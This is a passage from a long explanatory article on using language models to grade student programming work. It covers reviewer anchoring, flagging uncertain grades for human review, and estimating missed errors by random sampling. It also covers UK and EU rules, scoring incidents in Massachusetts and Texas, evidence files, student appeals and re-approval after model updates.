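| Too generous (right mark 2) | 1.93 | 1.81 | −0.11 (−0.63 to 0.41) |

When the score was too harsh, the remaining gap was 22 per cent larger under the AI label, after adjusting for the teachers' subject, county and background. The unadjusted averages differ by 0.20 of a point, or 14 per cent. When the score was too generous, the label made no measurable difference, but the interval is wide enough to include an effect as large as the one for harsh scores.

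The errors teachers made when the suggested score was labeled as a colleague's may matter more for a course. A teacher who left the suggested 5 unchanged would have been 3 points off. Even with a checklist, teachers who saw this label were still off by an average of 1.38 points when the suggestion was too harsh and 1.93 when it was too generous, so they corrected only about half of the first error and a third of the second. No group graded the same exercise without a suggested score, so it is unclear how much of the remaining error came from anchoring. Some teachers may have given credit for effort.

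The label's effect is better established than its explanation. Goulas et al. attribute much of the effect to teachers seeing a harsh AI as competent. But they asked about competence only after the teachers had graded, and they report that teachers rated the AI's ability below the colleague's in both scenarios.

In *Understanding teacher perceptions of AI grading recommendations*, Goulas and Megalokonomou (2024) registered a study of 600 teachers in two groups, one for each label. They did not mention separate harsh and generous scores in the public registration. Their main registered outcome was how close teachers came to the suggested score, but the published outcome is how close they came to the right mark. The contrast between harsh and generous errors is therefore worth testing again.

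A single short exercise can show that a label changes what reviewers do even when the right mark is easy to find, but not how large the effect would be for an instructor reviewing 90 programs at the end of term. That instructor has no checklist giving the right grade for design, is probably tired by the fiftieth program, and may have learned from experience where the model goes wrong. Goulas and colleagues say that ambiguity and time pressure could make reviewers either rely more on the AI or judge more independently. The effect was clear among humanities teachers and close to zero among science and mathematics teachers. This hints that it may be stronger for subjective work, but the intervals for some of the subgroup comparisons overlap.

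Reviewers who distrust AI may still accept its mistakes. Megalokonomou told Dolan (2026), in *Teachers say they distrust AI but still accept its harsh grading mistakes*, that the teachers rated AI as less fair and less competent than a colleague, yet deferred to its harsh grades. *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025), however, found that people who were sceptical of AI caught more of its errors than people who favoured it. Both findings can be true because a group can be sceptical on average and still defer too much, while its most sceptical members catch the most errors.

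Beck and colleagues had 2,784 people check emissions figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from company reports. Participants who had to supply the correct value whenever they marked a figure as wrong accepted more wrong figures than those who only had to mark errors. Bonus payments for accuracy had no consistent effect. A grading system that requires a written reason to change a grade, but only a click to approve it, could discourage corrections in the same way. Asking for the same short comment in both cases would be better.

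People can also give a model too little weight. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues found that AI predictions didn't improve radiologists' performance on average, because the radiologists underweighted them and treated them as independent of their own information. The researchers concluded that, unless people can overcome these mistakes, most cases should go to either a person or the AI alone, rather than to a person assisted by the AI.

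The simplest precaution is to hide the model's grade until the reviewer has entered one. This also protects later research on the grades. Beck and colleagues point out that agreement between reviewers can overstate quality if they have all seen the same suggestion. A model trained on grades that reviewers had merely approved would also be learning from its own output.

### Sending uncertain grades to a person

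Selective review is meant to save effort by having people read only the programs the model is likely to have graded badly. One way to find them is to have the model grade each program several times. If 19 of 20 runs give the same grade, that grade stands, but if the runs are split among three grades, a person reviews the program.

Korthals, Akrong and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Reliable LLM Grading Through Self-Consistency and Selective Human Review*, tested selective human review on answers from 46 graduate students to 130 programming questions. Three small OpenAI models each graded every answer 20 times. The researchers flagged an answer if its most common score came up in less than 70 per cent of the runs, a cut-off they chose on the first assignment and applied to four others. They then replaced each flagged score with one that a randomly chosen human grader had already given, so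 nobody regraded the flagged answers.

| Four later assignments | Student grades within the range of the human graders | Grading time saved |
|---|---|---|
| Three models combined, no review | 26% to 56% | All |
| Three models combined, flagged answers regraded | 85% to 91% | 26% to 58% |
| gpt-oss-20b alone, flagged answers regraded | 52% to 80% | 78% to 87% |

Without review, the combined models gave one student a grade 3.2 points below the human range on a 10-point scale, but with review no grade was more than 0.4 points outside the range. The single model saved much more time because it flagged fewer answers, but more errors remained.

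These results probably overstate how well the method works. The replacement scores came from the same people who defined the target range, so they were more likely to fall inside it. Those people had also graded without seeing the model's scores, so the simulation leaves out any anchoring on them. Finally, the rubrics deducted fixed amounts for specific faults, and applying them is a more definite task than judging design.

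Results are similar for short written answers. *CHiL(L)Grader* (Raikote, Randl and colleagues, 2026) could leave 35 to 65 per cent of answers to a model while keeping its weighted kappa at 0.80 or more, so people still had to grade at least a third. *Confidence Estimation in Automatic Short Answer Grading with LLMs* (Cong, Hahn and colleagues, 2026) set aside the 40 per cent of science answers with the least certain grades. The model's accuracy was 70 per cent on all the answers and 90 per cent on the rest. Out of every 100 answers, it graded about 30 wrongly, and people reading the 40 set aside would have found about 24 of those errors, leaving about 6 among the other 60.

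Cong and colleagues needed more than the model's own confidence to get that result. They trained a separate classifier on about 450 answers that people had already graded. The classifier combined three measures of the model's confidence, the length of the answer, and how mixed the human grades were for similar answers. A course could build a similar classifier for program design, but if human graders disagree about nearly every program, the mix of human grades won't help separate the hard cases from the easy ones.

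Here is how selective review might work out for 200 programs. Suppose the model makes large errors on 56 of them, the 28 per cent that the bell curve gave for Craps, and that flags catch 60 per cent of those errors. Suppose the flags also pick out a quarter of the other programs unnecessarily:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large error | 34 | 22 | 56 |
| No large error | 36 | 108 | 144 |
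| Total | 70 | 130 | 200 |

Reading 70 programs at ten minutes each takes nearly 12 hours, compared with 33 hours for all 200. But 22 students, or 11 per cent of the class, still get a badly wrong grade. If the flags caught 80 per cent of the errors, roughly the rate implied by the results of Cong and colleagues, 11 students would still get a badly wrong grade.

The calculation assumes that reviewers fully correct every error they are sent. If they saw the model's grade first and responded as the Greek teachers did to a harsh AI score, they would reduce a 30-point error to about 16 points, which is still more than a letter grade if each letter covers ten points.

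Flagging can also treat students unequally, as Williamson warns, because a person and a model apply slightly different criteria. If the model is 5 points more generous than the instructor, students whose programs are flagged will score 5 points lower on average than similar students whose programs aren't. The course can adjust the model's grades to match the instructor's average, but the differences in criteria will remain.

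### Why confident errors escape

Grading a program repeatedly shows how much the model's grade varies, but not whether the grade is right. If a model overrates the design of programs with many comments, it will probably do so in 20 runs out of 20, and the agreement between runs will make the grade look trustworthy.

In *When Can We Trust LLM Graders?*, Vasquez Ferrer, Turgut and colleagues (2026) had seven language models each judge five times whether a science answer met a rubric item. The five verdicts were unanimous 89.5 per cent of the time, yet roughly a quarter of the majority verdicts were wrong. Even if every split vote had produced a wrong verdict, more than half of the errors would have come from unanimous votes. If half of the split votes had, the share would have been about four-fifths.

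Asking the model how confident it was worked better, and took one run instead of five. The stated confidence was closer to the model's actual accuracy, but it was still a poor guide to which verdicts were wrong. Given one right and one wrong verdict, the model had stated higher confidence in the right one only about 57 to 64 per cent of the time (counting ties as half), where guessing would give 50. A course that wanted no more than 10 per cent of its automatic verdicts to be wrong could have accepted 31 per cent of the larger models' verdicts on one set of answers, 17 per cent on another and 4 per cent on the third.

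The 2021 networks always give the same file the same grade, so rerunning them would not help identify grades to review. A course could instead flag programs on which the ten networks disagree. But the `report` program with nonsense names has the same 33 feature values as the original, so the networks will disagree by the same amount on both versions, and no cut-off for disagreement can flag one without the other.

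Combining different language models helps only with mistakes they don't share. The three combined models in the study by Korthals and colleagues probably did better because they made different mistakes. Setting the temperature to zero can make the flags less useful, because it removes much of the variation they depend on, and it doesn't make the grades more accurate.

### Estimating what the flags missed

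A course can only find out how many grading errors remain among the unflagged programs by having people grade some of them. The course should choose these programs at random, because an instructor who picks out suspicious-looking ones will miss errors that don't look suspicious. The graders shouldn't see the model's grades, or anchoring will make the model look more accurate than it is.

Researchers already use random samples to check AI grading. *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (2026) compared AI scores with those of two human graders on a random 117 responses, about a tenth of the total, and found correlations above 0.9. In a class of 200, though, a tenth would be only 20 programs, which is too few for a precise estimate.

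Suppose the course draws 30 of the 130 unflagged programs. If 22 of the 130 have large errors, the sample will contain about five:

```
estimated missed errors = (errors in sample / sample size) × unflagged programs
                        = (5 / 30) × 130
                        = about 22
```

The 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 10 to 40 programs. That is too wide to tell whether the flags improved between one assignment and the next, but it shows that the course has a problem. A sample with no large errors would be encouraging but not conclusive, since ten of the 130 programs could still have one. Grading the 30 sampled programs takes five hours. People would then be reading half the class's work, including the 70 flagged programs.

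Repeating the sample for each assignment makes the estimate more precise. With 20 errors in 120 programs from four similar assignments, the interval for the error rate would narrow from about 8–31 per cent to about 12–23 per cent. Continued sampling can also reveal changes in the students' programs or in the model.

The sample for human review should include enough programs with very high and very low machine grades. A team led by the University of Cambridge tested three leading AI systems, current in April 2026, on more than 750 psychology essays, and found that they often graded the best essays too low and the weakest too high. A course can sample more heavily from programs with extreme grades and weight the results to correct for this.

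When the model's grade and the person's grade differ widely, either may be wrong. Before changing a grade, the course should have a second person grade the program, also without seeing the earlier grades. If the second person's grade is close to the model's, the first person is more likely to have misjudged the program.

When the model is wrong, correcting only the sampled programs' grades would be unfair to students outside the sample whose grades have the same kind of error. Williamson asks whether people should re-mark every response because of one bad mark that nobody can explain. If the cause is clear, for example that the model mistakes long comments for good structure, the course could regrade only the programs with long comments, though it would then judge those students by slightly different criteria from the rest. Such questions are easier to settle before grading starts. The course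 might decide, for instance, that people will grade the whole assignment if a sample of 30 contains more than three large grading errors.

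## Rules, responsibility and appeals when grades reach students

Regulators, university policies and data-protection law already limit how far a model may decide a student's grade, so a course can't settle all of these questions itself. The rules are stricter for a school pupil's programming project than for an undergraduate's.

### School and vocational qualifications in England

In September 2023, Ofqual told the organisations that award regulated qualifications, such as A levels, that they could not use AI as the sole marker of students' work. Ofqual (2024) said this was because its rules require human judgement in marking decisions, and because bias, inaccuracy or a lack of transparency could make the marks unfair. According to Gateway Qualifications' *AI not permitted as the sole marker of learners' work*, the rule also applies when a school or college does the marking, since Ofqual's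 definition of an assessor requires a person. A teacher therefore can't leave the marking of an A level programming project to a model.

Ofqual updated its policy on 16 July 2026, but the restriction still applies. Ofqual wrote that "our regulatory approach remains the same" in its announcement, which BATOD reproduced in *Update to Ofqual's approach to regulating the use of artificial intelligence*. RM, which is adding AI marking to its exam platform, notes in *The implications of Ofqual's AI policy update for digital assessment* that some countries want to move faster than Ofqual's requirements appear to allow.

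Teachers may still use AI to help them mark. NCFE, another awarding organisation, requires schools and colleges to train assessors to use AI, make clear who is accountable for the final marks, and give guidance on what to do when an assessor and the AI disagree. NCFE accepts that these requirements may reduce the time saved.

Ofqual also doesn't count computer marking as AI when the system applies marking criteria fixed by human experts and can't adapt beyond them. Orr's written rules about the syntax tree would probably be excluded on that basis. The 2021 networks are harder to classify, because their weights stay fixed after training but no expert chose those weights.

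The e-Assessment Association, whose membership includes technology providers, argues for moving faster in *The eAA responds to Ofqual's AI update*. It says that human markers also get tired and drift, so regulators should ask whether AI makes marking fairer and more accurate rather than whether it is perfect. This is reasonable, given how little the King's College graders agreed about elegance. The association also cites a project in which AI agreed with moderated marks more than 91 per cent of the time, but it gives no baseline, and a model that gives every student the same grade can score that well when most of the grades are similar.

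### University coursework

Ofqual's rule doesn't cover university coursework. England's universities answer to the Office for Students, which can impose sanctions and insists that assessments reliably measure students' knowledge and skills, according to EconoTimes' *England Regulator Urges Universities to Make AI-Era Grades Reliable* (2026). The regulator's immediate worry was students submitting AI-written work, but a grade from a model would presumably have to meet the same standard. In November 2026 the regulator and Advance HE, a university teaching charity, published research and guidance on AI. Wonkhe's *OfS has handed SUs a rulebook for challenging how universities handle AI* (2026) picks out paragraphs that students' unions can raise with their universities.

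A lot depends on the university or even the department. According to Daka (2026), in *How do Imperial educators use AI for assessment?*, Imperial College London has strict rules for students but apparently no firm guidance for lecturers, whose practices range from automated problem sets to AI-assisted marking.

Two Australian universities have clearer rules, which Biranchi Poudyal, a doctoral researcher in AI governance, compares in *University AI updates need renewed academic approval* (Internet Policy Review, 2026). The University of Sydney prohibits AI-generated marks in summative assessment, which counts towards a student's result, but allows approved tools for practice work and feedback. The University of Melbourne lets AI help staff evaluate students' work if staff review its output and remain responsible for the academic judgement. At Sydney, a model could comment on a draft of the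 `calc` program but could not set the 55 on the student's record. At Melbourne, an instructor could start from the model's 55, and the fairness of the grade would depend on how carefully the instructor checked the model's mark.

### Academic judgement

Students in England and Wales who are unhappy with how their university handled a complaint can go to the Office of the Independent Adjudicator (OIA). The Higher Education Act 2004 bars the OIA from reviewing academic judgement. A student who got 55 for design and thinks the program deserved 70 can't ask the OIA to decide which mark is right.

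The OIA defines academic judgement as a judgement on a matter where "the opinion of an academic expert is essential". A decision isn't academic judgement just because an academic made it. The OIA can look into the facts of a case and the fairness of the process, including whether anyone with the right expertise formed a view of the work.

Jim Dickinson argues in Wonkhe's *AI marking could cost universities their get out of jail free card* (2026) that AI marking may weaken universities' protection from such complaints. That protection depends on an expert having looked at the work, and the OIA can investigate who or what decided the mark because that is a question of fact. Universities usually answer that an academic checks and signs off the model's mark, but reviewers tend to stay close to a number they have already seen. Dickinson concludes that the model saves time only if the academic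 skips most of the thinking a mark requires, in which case the mark is no longer the academic's own judgement.

That last step may be too strong. An instructor can read a whole program, consider the model's 55 and agree with it, much as a lecturer might approve a teaching assistant's grade. In those cases the usual defence, that judgement stays with the educator, is sound, but it is hard to prove that the instructor did this. In a case the OIA summarised in July 2025, an MBA student claimed that AI had written the feedback on a dissertation. The university denied it, and the OIA found it reasonable to give the marker's own account more weight than an AI detector's result. If the marker had said that they approved a grade proposed by a model, the OIA might have asked more questions, which an instructor who had approved 90 grades in 20 minutes would struggle to answer.

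Hiding the model's grade until the reviewer enters one would help here as well, because the system would then have a dated record of the instructor's own grade. If a student won such a complaint, the university would probably grade the work afresh, since the OIA can't decide what grade it deserves.

### European AI and data-protection law

The EU's AI Act classifies systems intended to evaluate learning outcomes as high-risk, so universities will have to meet requirements that include human oversight and keeping logs. The Act originally set August 2026 as the start date, but according to Poudyal, the European Commission announced in July 2026 that the rules will apply from 2 December 2027.

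The Act makes an exception for some narrow or preparatory tasks that pose no significant risk and don't materially influence the decision, unless the system profiles individuals. One example in the Act's preamble is software that checks a teacher's finished grades against that teacher's usual pattern and flags anomalies. A model that proposes a grade for an instructor to confirm would have a much weaker claim to the exception, because it is meant to influence the grade.

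The Act puts most duties on the "provider" of a system and fewer on the "deployer", the organisation using it. A department that trains its own grading model and puts it into use would normally be the provider. A university can also become a provider by changing the intended purpose of a system that wasn't high-risk so that it becomes high-risk. A lecturer who starts grading coursework with a general-purpose chatbot could therefore create obligations that nobody at the university had planned for.

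Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation already restricts decisions based solely on automated processing if they have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. It allows them only if they are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on the person's explicit consent. In the contract and consent cases, the person must be able to obtain human intervention and contest the decision. A grade that decides whether a student can stay on the course probably has a significant enough effect for Article 22 to apply, but a design grade worth a fifth of one assignment may not.

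A decision can still fall under Article 22 even if a person clicks to confirm it. In a 2023 case about the German credit-scoring company SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a score can itself be an automated decision if the lender draws strongly on it. A university whose staff nearly always accept the model's grade could face a similar argument. The UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 relaxed the UK version of the restriction but kept the rights to be informed, to obtain human intervention and to challenge the decision. It treats a decision as solely automated if no person had a meaningful part in it.

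### Wrong scores in Massachusetts and Texas

In 2025 a technical fault gave the wrong score to about 1,400 of 750,000 essays in the Massachusetts state tests, affecting 145 districts, as Boston.com reported in *More than 1,000 MCAS essays scored incorrectly due to AI mishap* (2025). The state had sent preliminary results to school districts so that they could report problems before families received the full reports. In mid-July, a teacher at an elementary school in Lowell noticed scores that didn't fit the students' essays. When the district's assistant superintendent re-rated three of them, one score changed by one point, another by two, and the third rose from 0 to 6 out of 7. The testing contractor, Cognia, then had the affected essays rescored, and the state said the problem was resolved by early August.

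The state was already checking the machine's scores. According to Massachusetts DESE's *Scoring Student Answers to Constructed-Response Questions and Essays*, people give a second score to 10 per cent of essays in grades 3 to 8 and to every essay in grade 10. If that 10 per cent was a random sample and all the faulty scores came from grades 3 to 8, about 140 of them would also have had a human score. But even if each of those 140 was wrong by 6 points, they would have raised the average error across some 75,000 comparisons by only about a hundredth of a point. To catch a fault like this, someone has to look at the largest individual gaps as well as the average.

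The window for reporting problems is worth copying. A course could send provisional grades to its instructors a few days before releasing them to students. This would mostly catch glaring errors, such as a zero for a good program, because hardly anyone would notice a 60 that should have been 72.

Texas has had a longer dispute over machine scoring. Schools asked the state to rescore 64,489 answers from its spring 2026 reading tests, nearly three times as many as the year before (Menchaca, 2026, *STAAR rescoring requests from Texas schools triple in one year*). People did all the rescoring and raised more than 13,300 scores, about one for every five requests. Computers had originally graded 58 per cent of the raised scores and people the rest, according to Bot Mutiny's *Texas STAAR Rescoring Requests Nearly Triple as Schools Challenge Computer Grading* (2026), which summarises the same reporting.

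Those percentages don't show that the computer made more mistakes than people. Schools chose which answers to challenge, and the computer may have set up to three-quarters of the state's exam scores alone, since people review at least a quarter. In a separate annual review, experts corrected scores for short typed answers, which raised the official ratings of nine campuses and five districts. A state spokesperson told The Texas Tribune that the computer had graded none of those answers.

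### The evidence file

Before a model's grades reach students, the institution should have a written file that lets someone outside the course judge whether the grades are good enough for their purpose. Here is what it might contain for a model that grades design in one assignment for 200 students. As in the earlier example of selective review, people grade the 70 programs that the system flags and a random 30 of the other 130. All the results are invented.

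| Item | Example entry |
|---|---|
| Intended use | The design grade for Rock-Paper-Scissors, worth 20% of the assignment; not for other assignments or misconduct cases |
| Person responsible | The course leader, by name |
| Origin of the training grades | 480 programs from 2023 to 2025; six assistants, one grade per program, same rubric throughout |
| Agreement | On 160 programs from 2026, average error of 9 points; 12 if everyone gets the median grade; 10 between two instructors |
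| Validity tests | Grade fell for 17 of 20 programs given nonsense names, but rose for 8 of 20 given an unused function; a linter now sends programs with unused functions to a person |
| Group tests | Students new to programming graded 3 points lower than others, relative to the instructor's grades; margin of error 5 points |
| Version | Model, prompt, rubric, settings and the cut-off for flagging, all dated |
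| Monitoring | 30 random unflagged programs, graded without sight of the model's grade; all gaps over 25 points listed |
| Stopping rule | Four or more large errors among the 30: people grade the whole assignment |
| Notice | The text students received, and the date, before they submitted |
| Appeal | Who regrades, the deadline, and what the regrader may see |

A file is more useful if it includes results that count against the model. The unused-function test shows a way to raise a grade without improving the program, and the file records what the course did about it. The group result could be chance or a real disadvantage of several points, so the course should repeat the comparison when it has more data.

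The agreement entry records a modest result. The model does only 3 points better than giving every student the median grade, though its grades are about as close to one instructor's as another instructor's are. Reporting only "91 per cent accuracy" would give a head of department a very different impression of the same result.

The exact stopping rule also matters. The table shows how often two versions would stop the release, depending on how many of the 130 unflagged programs have large errors:

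| Programs with large errors, out of 130 | Stop at four or more in the sample | Stop at three or more |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1% | 8% |
| 10 | 17% | 42% |
| 22 | 81% | 93% |

With 22 bad grades, the looser rule lets the release go ahead about one time in five. The stricter rule lets fewer of these releases through, but it would often make staff grade everything when there were only ten bad grades. Either rule could be reasonable. Staff should choose between them before seeing the sample, because afterwards they would be tempted to pick the one that saves them work.

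### Telling students and hearing appeals

Copeland (2026), in *The risks of letting AI mark assessments and give feedback*, warns that students often distrust AI as a grader and that universities risk their reputations by using it. Dickinson agrees that students tend to oppose AI marking in surveys, but thinks that survey questions miss what matters, such as what kind of marking it is and whether a person is involved. A notice to students should answer those questions. For this assignment it could read:

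> A computer model gives the first grade for the design of your program, which counts for 20 per cent of this assignment. Instructors grade every program the system flags and a random sample of the others. Your results page will say whether a person graded yours. If not, you have ten working days to ask an instructor to grade it, and you don't need to give a reason. The instructor will not see the model's grade, and the new grade will replace it, whether higher or lower.

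The last sentence of the notice is open to debate. Many students would prefer an appeal that could only raise their grade. But suppose that the model's and the instructor's grades both have random errors with a standard deviation of 15 points. A student who always appealed and kept the higher grade would end up about 8 points above their true score on average, even if neither grader was generous. Students who didn't know this, or didn't like to complain, would be at a disadvantage. Letting the new grade stand either way avoids this problem, but it may deter some badly graded students from appealing.

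An instructor who hears an appeal should grade the program afresh rather than judge whether the model's grade looks reasonable. Williamson lists "contestability and redress" among the UK government's five principles for regulating AI, and a student gets little redress if the instructor only glances at the program and approves the old grade.

Appeals also take time. Nobody has read the 100 programs that were neither flagged nor sampled. If 30 of the students who wrote them appeal, the course spends another five hours on grading, and if all 100 appeal, it saves no time.

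### How much evidence the stakes require

The file for a design grade worth 20 per cent of one assignment doesn't have to be as strong as the file for an exam. If the assignment is one of four with equal weight and coursework is half of the module, an error of 25 points in the design grade moves the coursework average by 1.25 points and the module mark by about 0.6. That makes no difference to most students, but it could make someone within 0.6 of the pass mark fail the module.

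One solution is to have a person grade every program for which a plausible scoring error could change the student's overall result. There may be few of these, and reading them takes much less work than reading everything. Massachusetts does something broadly similar for whole exams by having a person score every grade 10 essay, presumably because more depends on the result.

If the same model set the whole mark for a final exam in program design, every large error could matter. The institution would need a much bigger test, more programs graded twice and tighter limits on differences between groups. Williamson finds that current evidence doesn't support a general case for AI marking in high-stakes qualifications, and asks for evidence about the particular students and type of task. A good result on Travel would therefore not be enough to approve the model for Craps.

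### Why an update reopens approval

Poudyal imagines a university that approves a tool to draft feedback. After an update, the tool also proposes and uploads grades, while the lecturer clicks "Confirm". The lecturer still formally decides, but nobody approved the tool for a role in grading. Poudyal argues that universities should require new academic approval for changes like this, and also when a person steps in later in the process than before. The academic in charge of the assessment should make that approval decision, with evidence from technical staff and help from students in identifying harms.

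Similarly, the EU's AI Act generally requires a new assessment when a high-risk system that has already passed one is substantially modified. A university's own test can reasonably be stricter, because a new version of the language model, a reworded prompt or a different cut-off for flagging may change many grades without changing the tool's purpose. After any such change, the agreement figures in the file apply only to the old version.

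A course can check for this with little work by keeping a fixed set of, say, 60 past programs with their human grades and the old version's grades. After an update, staff run the new version on all 60. If the two versions' grades for the same program typically differ by about 10 points, the average shift between versions has a margin of error of about 2.5 points, so the test would reveal a clear move towards harsher or more generous grading.

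Staff should also compare the two versions' grades for each program, because the average error can hide large changes. Both versions might be 9 points off the human grades on average, while the grades for 15 of the 60 programs change by more than 10 points. Instructors should regrade those 15 without seeing either version's grade, repeat the validity tests and update the file before the new version grades anyone's work. If the supplier has changed the model without warning during grading, the course may have to withhold the grades already produced, because two different models will have graded students on the same assignment.
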